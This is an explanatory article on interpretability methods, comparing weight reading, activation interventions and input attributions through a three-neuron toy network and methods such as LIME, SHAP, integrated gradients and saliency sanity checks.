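# Three research lines in interpretability: reading weights, intervening on activations, and explaining inputs and outputs

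## What an explanation of a neural network can start from

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does and how it does it. This research is needed even though engineers write the program that trains the network and can print out every number in the trained network. The program determines only how the network learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that nobody specifies what the network ends up learning, and that the printed numbers come with no labels.

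A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say, or codes for pieces of text) and turns it into another list of numbers by passing it through layers. A simple layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ is a grid of weights, $b$ is a list of constants that also count as weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. The ReLU looks trivial, but without some such bend a stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication.

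Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network would do on any input. Activations differ from input to input. The activations from one run record what the network did on that input, and they are lost when the run ends unless someone saves them.

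### The transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that much later interpretability work uses.

Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. A researcher can therefore split the stream at any depth exactly into the embedding and the output of each earlier layer.

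The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and their job is to move information between token positions. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. One head then computes

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i.$$

The number $A_{ij}$ measures how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The head computes it by comparing a "query" $W_Q x_i$ with a "key" $W_K x_j$, then scaling the results so that they add up to one for each $i$. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The four $W$ matrices are weights, which are fixed after training, while $A$ is an activation that depends on the text.

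The MLP layer works on each position separately. It is the simple layer from above, plus a second matrix that writes the result back into the stream, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their equations.)

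Without its blocks, a transformer reduces to $W_U W_E$, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the score for one token coming straight after another. The entry for "Obama" after "Barack", for example, should be high. The table is a complete explanation of this simple model, and a researcher can compute it from the weights without running the model. With one attention layer added, the weights still give the rule by which a head selects source tokens, but which tokens it selects depends on the text.

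### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to explain a network can start from three different things, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Research line | Evidence | Least access it needs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining inputs and outputs | How outputs vary as the researcher varies the inputs | Queries | Input attributions (a score for each part of the input) or a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the network) |
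| Intervening on activations | How the output changes when the researcher alters an activation during a run | A run that the researcher can record and alter | A circuit: the components and connections that cause a behaviour |
| Reading weights | The trained parameters | The stored weights and the architecture | The learned algorithm, or a piece of it |

A simpler machine makes it easier to see what each line of research can learn. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a supermarket cash register to explain three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of representation and algorithm, it may add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it may work in binary. At the level of implementation, gears or silicon perform the steps. Somebody who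 only types in prices and reads totals can establish that the register adds, and can find prices for which the total is wrong. They cannot tell whether it uses decimal or binary, because both give the same totals. Jamming gears shows which parts affect the total. Learning the procedure requires examining the wiring or running a long series of well-chosen jams.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a very short example of an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They feed it the words "The truth is the", set three neurons in one MLP layer to 10 at the last token, and let the run continue. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". Since nothing else changed, this is causal evidence, but it is narrow. It shows what happens when the three neurons are forced to 10, not what they do on that sentence without intervention.

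Some of what researchers extract from weights does not describe an algorithm. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which proposes using a language model to interpret another network's weights, cites a 2020 result by Unterthiner and colleagues. They predicted the performance of trained networks from summary statistics of the weights, without running the networks on any data, and achieved an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect). This shows that the weights contain usable structure, but it doesn't explain how any of those networks reaches an answer.

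External testers of AI systems use their own terms for access, which don't quite match the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as some activations or the probabilities of output tokens, and white-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as full activations, weights and architecture, and puts further training in a separate "outside-the-box" category. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone which experiments an auditor could run.

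A researcher can also study a model's runs without having a copy of its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a service that keeps large open models on its own machines. A researcher sends it a description of an experiment, and the service runs the model with the requested alterations and returns the saved activations. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar interfaces for companies that want outside testing of a model without handing over its weights.

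Most outsiders who want to study the strongest commercial models can only try to explain their inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to internals as currently highly limited and dependent on what the developer chooses to allow. Work on internals has therefore relied on models with downloadable weights, often weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The count dates from 2024, but much of the best-known evidence for circuits comes from that period.

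Gradient methods don't fit neatly in one row of the table. They compute how fast the output changes as each input number changes. This calculation works backwards through the weights, so it needs white-box access in the sense of Charnock and colleagues. But two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their internal computations differ. The weights are a convenient way to calculate a fact about inputs and outputs, so gradient scores belong with input-output explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead puts "attributional" methods in a category of their own, next to "behavioural" ones.

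Circuit work mostly mixes weights and activations. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, show the mixture in one formula. It concerns learned features, meaning directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable, and it uses a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a layer using only a few learned features at a time. The influence of an earlier learned feature on a later one, at token $t$, is

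$$a(t) \times (d \cdot e)$$

where $a(t)$ is how active the earlier feature is, $d$ is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and $e$ is the direction that the later feature reads. The product $d \cdot e$ comes from the transcoder's weights and is the same for all inputs. If it equals 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2, and an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

This division of labour is not strict. A more reliable version of the formula adds a term between $d$ and $e$ to account for the layers in between, and that term depends on the input. Strong connections in the weights can also go unused when the network runs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a method that describes learned features from weights, but its last step runs the network on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature. They also found that weights alone can be misleading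 when a feature responds to context.

Probes are a different sort of mixture. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from recorded activations, without intervening on them. The resulting weakness, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), is that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it, and the model may not use it at all.

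### The word "mechanistic"

The literature's names for these approaches are a poor guide to the evidence behind a given paper. In the 2010s, "interpretability" usually meant post-hoc explanation, which describes why a trained model, often an image classifier, gave a particular output. The typical product was a saliency map, which colours the pixels that mattered most. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares this approach to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response but not the mind. In 2020 Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were by then attracting a lot of doubt. Elhage and colleagues compared the new work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

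The word "mechanistic" later came to be used more widely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings now in use. The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural meaning covers work from a particular community, which grew up largely around AI safety and for some years published mostly on blogs and forums. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research.

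Whether a method counts as mechanistic depends on which meaning of the term is used. A probe is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. A behavioural test that uses only inputs and outputs is not mechanistic in either technical sense, but may be in both cultural ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of the confusion. One popular guide from 2022 counted activation patching (replacing an activation in one run with its value from another) as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper it credited with the technique. Gradient attribution, which the term was supposed to exclude, has since become a tool for finding circuits. Some researchers want a stricter standard, under which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output, and most early circuit work would not meet it. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*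 noted that the field still had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

The outcome of this argument matters little. Readers can judge an explanation better by asking what the researchers observed and what they changed. Davies and Khakzar also don't treat the two traditions as rivals, since a doctor may need to know which part of a scan led to a particular diagnosis, regardless of what researchers have learned about the network's circuits.

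### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

With full access to a network, one can try to write down what each neuron responds to, then read the weights as links between known things. This sometimes works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The paper checked whether this neuron was detecting something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it wasn't.

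A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Its activation is ambiguous, because a high value could mean a cat or a car. The weights between such neurons are even more ambiguous. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

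Researchers also have no particular reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to be meaningful. If they rotated the whole stream, so that every entry became a blend of the old entries, and rotated all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. They have some reason to expect neurons in an MLP layer to be meaningful, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers call such a set of directions a privileged basis. Neurons in a privileged basis can still respond to unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron does.

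Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why. It holds that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in a network small enough to inspect completely. They made up data in which each input $x$ lists the strengths of several features, and trained a network to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then recover it:

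$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

With five features and only two numbers in $h$, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When all of them were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it kept more than two, which the same network without the ReLU never did.

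A small example shows what the ReLU contributes. Five directions of length one are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The two readings of 0.31 are interference, false traces of features that are absent. If every entry of $b$ is −0.31, only feature 1 remains after the ReLU, at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each cancels most of the other, and the only reading that remains is for feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is independently active a tenth of the time, two or more coincide on only about 8 percent of inputs, so fitting five features into two dimensions may be worth the occasional error.

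Elhage and colleagues' experiment proves that superposition occurs in some networks, but they called it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Bereska and Gavves list two possible causes of polysemantic neurons besides superposition, so finding such neurons does not prove that a network uses it. The network might have no more learned features than neurons, with the features' directions at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Or noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, might push the network to spread each learned feature over several neurons for redundancy.

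If the learned features are only tilted, a suitable rotation will line them up with the axes, so that each can be read separately. If they are in superposition, there are more features than axes, and no rotation can separate them. Finding them requires a method that looks for more directions than the layer has neurons, such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

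## One small network explained in three ways

Nobody knows in advance what the right explanation of a large network is, so it is hard to see what each line of research gets right or misses. A network with three neurons doesn't have this problem. The one below adapts an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats interpretability as a branch of statistical inference. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis of its brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to emotion.)

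The input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two neurons each copy it, and the output combines the copies:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = (a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

If $x = 0$, every number in the network is 0. If $x = 1$, then $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and their sum is 2. The last term, which is the third neuron, subtracts 1 and so stops the output from rising above 1. If only one of $a$ and $b$ were 1, the sum would be 1, the third neuron would stay at 0, and the output would still be 1. The network therefore has two routes from input to output, and either one is enough to produce an output of 1.

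### Explaining the inputs and outputs

Someone who can only send queries learns that 0 gives 0 and 1 gives 1. The obvious surrogate, $y = x$, is simple and fits both data points. It contains no information about the two routes, and nobody could infer them from these data, because a single-neuron network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the formula $y = x^2$ would both give the same two answers.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. On this data, the surrogate $y = x$ has perfect behavioural faithfulness, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it has no intermediate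 steps to compare with $a$ and $b$.

### Intervening on the activations

A researcher who can alter activations can try switching the neurons off and on:

| Input | Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set $a$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set $b$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set $a$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
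| 0 | Set $b$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablated only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Testing whole circuits goes wrong in a different way. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The third neuron counts here as part of the output step, so it stays on. To test the circuit {a}, the researcher sets $b$ to 0 and gets the right output for both inputs. The circuit {b} also passes. So does {a, b}, but it is bigger, so someone looking for the smallest faithful circuit finds two equally good answers, each of which leaves out half of the mechanism.

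Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us choose between {a} and {b}. If $a$ and $b$ swapped places, the network would be the same, so any rule that ignores the neurons' names has to rate {a} and {b} equally. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this result in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Wherever any one of several connections would be enough, the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one. Which one an automated search keeps may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which it tests the connections.

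The last two rows of the table do separate the candidates. When the researcher sets $a$ to 1 while $x$ is 0, the output rises to 1. The circuit {b} leaves out $a$, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting $b$ to 1 rules out {a} in the same way, leaving only {a, b}.

Switching a neuron on reveals something that switching it off does not because the two routes form an OR gate, either of which is enough to produce the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this with an AND gate, which needs both inputs, so turning one off breaks the output but turning on one alone does nothing. A researcher who doesn't know which gate is present has to try both directions.

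Switching $a$ off when $x = 1$ changes the output by 0, and switching it on when $x = 0$ changes it by 1. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between these two effects measures an interaction, which is how far the effect of one component depends on the state of the rest of the network. They found a large interaction for one attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Restoring the head's normal activation in a run on an altered prompt improved the model's preference for the right name by 2.58 logits on average. Replacing that activation in a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29.

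The result also depends on the value used for ablation. Zero is a natural choice here because both neurons are 0 when $x = 0$. A researcher can also replace an activation with its average, which would be 0.5 if $x$ is 0 and 1 equally often. Testing {a} this way means fixing $b$ at 0.5. The output for $x = 0$ is then 0.5 instead of 0, so {a} fails the test that it passed with zero ablation, and {b} fails in the same way.

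### Reading the weights

The weights show both routes without a single run. The neurons $a$ and $b$ have the same incoming weight, 1, and the same outgoing weights. The third neuron adds them up, subtracts 1, and feeds into the output with a weight of −1. It takes a few lines of algebra to turn this into a formula for every possible input:

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } 0 < x < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

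The formula predicts an output of 0.6 at $x = 0.3$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The surrogate $y = x$ gives 0.3 and 2, both wrong. The circuit {a}, with $b$ fixed at 0, gives 0.3 and 1. It is right at $x = 2$ because it still includes the third neuron, but wrong at $x = 0.3$ because half of the sum is missing.

Anyone could have queried the network at 0.3 and at 2, seen these outputs, and refuted $y = x$ without reading the weights. But the weights give a reason to try those inputs. They show that the slope changes at 0 and at 0.5, so it is worth querying the network on each side of these points, while thousands of queries above 0.5 would all return 1.

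A patient experimenter could also find the bends without the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that it is often possible to recover the weights of a ReLU network from its function alone, apart from the order of the neurons and their scale. (Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant, and halving its outgoing weights, makes no difference to the output.) But some networks have further equivalents, and this is one of them. Replace $a$ and $b$ with a single neuron $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ whose outgoing weights are twice as large:

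$$y = 2d - \mathrm{ReLU}(2d - 1).$$

This network has the same output as the original for every $x$, so queries cannot show whether there are two routes or one. Ablation can show this, because setting $d$ to 0 reduces this network's output to 0, while the original network still works on inputs of 0 and 1 when $a$ is set to 0.

The weights were easy to read here because there are few of them and each neuron has one obvious function. But they don't show which inputs the network will receive in use. If it receives only 0 and 1, the formula gives the same outputs as $y = x$.

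### Stating the task

None of these explanations is wrong about everything, and which one counts as good depends on what it is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers make the purpose explicit by specifying three things:

- the queries, meaning the questions about the network that the explanation must answer, and how much weight each one gets;
- the admissible explanations, such as straight-line formulas, or circuits made of certain neurons;
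- the error measure, which scores the explanation's answer to a query against the network's own behaviour.

Written as an equation, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the weighting of the queries, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$ for the network on its usual inputs, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ is the error measure. The formula gives the explanation's average error over the weighted queries. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error, not counting differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

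For the network with two routes, let the admissible explanations be the four possible circuits, and let the error be the share of wrong outputs when $x$ is 1 half of the time. A circuit treats every neuron outside it as stuck at 0, even when the query sets that neuron to 1. The errors are then:

| Circuit | No intervention | $a$ set to 0 | $b$ set to 0 | $a$ set to 1 | $b$ set to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
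| Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| {a} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual circuit test uses only the question in the first column, where three circuits tie at zero error, so the task is not identifiable. Using all five questions makes it identifiable, and the answer is {a, b}.

The table also shows that the ablations that changed nothing were informative. If {a} were the whole mechanism, ablating $a$ would reduce the output to 0. It doesn't, which counts against {a} if an explanation must predict the result of an ablation.

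Removing queries never rules out an explanation that has zero error, so a researcher can't make the task identifiable by using fewer queries.

The word "identifiability" comes from statistics, where it means that data of a given kind would single out one set of values for a model's parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply it to explanations of networks. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ over which algorithm it runs or where it runs it. The circuits {a} and {b} are incompatible because they put the same algorithm in different places. (The same authors counted the valid explanations of some very small trained networks and usually found many.)

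### Too many models, or too many causes

A task can fail to be identifiable for two reasons. One is underspecification, which means that too many models fit the behaviour. For example, $y = x$ and $y = x^2$ both match the network on 0 and 1, as do infinitely many other formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* links this problem mainly to methods that predict, including input attributions and probes, and its main remedy is to allow fewer explanations.

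If only straight lines are allowed, $y = x$ is the only formula that fits both points, so the task becomes identifiable, but the formula is still wrong at 0.3. The researcher assumed the formula was a straight line, so finding a unique answer is no evidence that the network computes a straight line. Adding the inputs 0.3 and 2 to the queries exposes the mistake, because no straight line passes through all four points.

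Overdetermination, in which several causes each suffice for the same effect, is a property of the network, and it mainly affects methods that intervene. Philosophers often illustrate it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. Defining a cause as something without which the effect wouldn't have happened therefore wrongly implies that neither rock broke it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers make the same mistake about networks when they ablate one component at a time.

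The remedy for overdetermination is to ask more questions, particularly about interventions. Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. Networks are unusually well suited to such tests because a researcher can run a model again on the same input as often as necessary, whereas nobody can replay the breaking of the bottle without Billy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this ability to having a time machine.

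Mueller separates overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, though Billy's would have if she had missed. Some components of language models are similar backups that take over when the main component fails. A researcher who has found the main component can ablate it and see what takes its place. When two routes are active together, the researcher has no such starting point, because neither stands out when tested alone.

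It is less clear how often large models are overdetermined in the strict sense. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so ablating one has at least a small effect. There is now more evidence of something similar in small models. Chen and colleagues found OR gates in GPT-2 small, mostly joining components with the same function. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. Replacing a whole group's activations changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer.

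Yavuz could establish this by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The number of subsets doubles with every extra neuron, so nobody can do the same for a whole model. It was also obvious which interventions would separate the routes in the three-neuron network. In a larger network, a second route may be active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding such interventions there as an open problem. Until someone finds them, it recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the evidence. For {a} and {b}, that would mean reporting that either route suffices.

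Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One possible answer is that it only has to be useful. Someone who needs to predict the output for 0 and 1 can safely use $y = x$. But if an engineer trusts the circuit {a} and deletes $a$ to stop the network from ever producing a 1, nothing will change.

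## Scoring the parts of an input

Input attributions explain a single prediction by scoring the parts of the input. For a rejected loan application, an old default might get a high score and income a low one. The three best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, and all compare the real input with altered versions of it. Each method alters the input differently, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

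### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small surrogate to the model's behaviour around one input. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
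3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
4. Pick a small number of words and fit a linear formula to the weighted probabilities. Each word's coefficient is its score.

For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, instead of deleting words.

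Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labeled 94 percent of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its test accuracy did not reveal.

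LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the units it scores. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why. A linear formula will also fit badly if the model's output is highly nonlinear near the input, though users can measure the fit on the samples. LIME's answers can also vary between runs, because each run draws different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's answers.

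### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among the inputs, and called the result SHAP. If $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the score of input $i$ is

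$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

In words: add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

The functions AND and OR have identical explanations at the input (1, 1), although setting one input to 0 changes the output of AND but not that of OR. An absent input is set to 0, and an input's score is the average of the changes it makes when added first and when added second. Adding input 1 first leaves AND at 0, and adding it second raises AND from 0 to 1, so its score is 1/2. For OR the changes are 1 and 0, and the average is again 1/2. Input 2 has the same scores by symmetry.

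As formulas, AND is $z_1 z_2$ and OR is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$. Shapley values split the shared product term equally between the two inputs, so each input scores 1/2 for AND and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for OR. The scores are even less helpful for exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. At (1, 1) both inputs score 0, yet changing either one flips the output.

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with three properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with no inputs present. An input that is already missing must score zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's score must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. But none of the properties requires a score to predict what happens when someone changes one input.

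The exact calculation uses every subset of the inputs, which means 1,024 subsets for ten inputs. Lundberg and Lee's faster version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights. With ten inputs, it gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that keeps either nine inputs or only one, and about 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the copy with nine inputs far more weight than the copy with one.

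These choices matter even for functions as simple as AND and OR. In the table below, LIME samples all four input combinations equally often, and $D^2$ is the number of inputs changed.

| Method | Score of each input, AND | Score of each input, OR |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that input alone to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.56 | 0.44 |
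| Shapley, absent inputs set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, absent inputs averaged over 0 and 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

A narrow kernel makes LIME's scores almost the same as the effect of changing one input, and a wide kernel brings them close to the Shapley values. The last row shows that the scores also depend on what "absent" means. SHAP normally fills in absent inputs with values from other examples, and in practice usually treats the inputs as independent. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the model's outputs for them count towards the score.

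Grouping has an equally large effect. Treating the two inputs as a single unit gives that unit a score of 1 for both AND and OR, so the explanation no longer shows the difference between the functions.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient is the cheapest score of all, but it can be zero for an input that matters. The three-neuron network from the previous section gives an output of 1 for every $x$ above 0.5, so its gradient at $x = 1$ is 0, although the output would be 0 without the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fix this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

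$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the three-neuron network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the score is 0 because the output is already 1 at 0.5. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Image researchers often use a black image as the baseline. A black pixel then always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, even if the model recognises the object by its black parts.

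The method is practical for large networks because 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. Like plain gradients, it gives the same scores for a network with two routes and its single-route equivalent.

Sundararajan and colleagues also compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated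 Gradients Attribution Method*. These proofs show which method follows from which axioms, but not whether a user with a particular question should want those axioms.

### Saliency maps on random networks

In the late 2010s, researchers often judged a saliency map by whether it highlighted the right object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this judgement was unreliable. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until no learned weights remained, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorise the wrong labels with over 95 percent accuracy, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

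Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost immediately if the comparison took signs into account, but stayed high if it ignored them. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input image, which already contains it.

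Defenders of these methods replied that the test was flawed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps from a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map would look different. When the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the original test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

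Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map made of pure noise passes the test easily, because it never resembles the original. If only the top layers are random, the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image as before, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they blurred the regions each map marked as important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than integrated gradients did.

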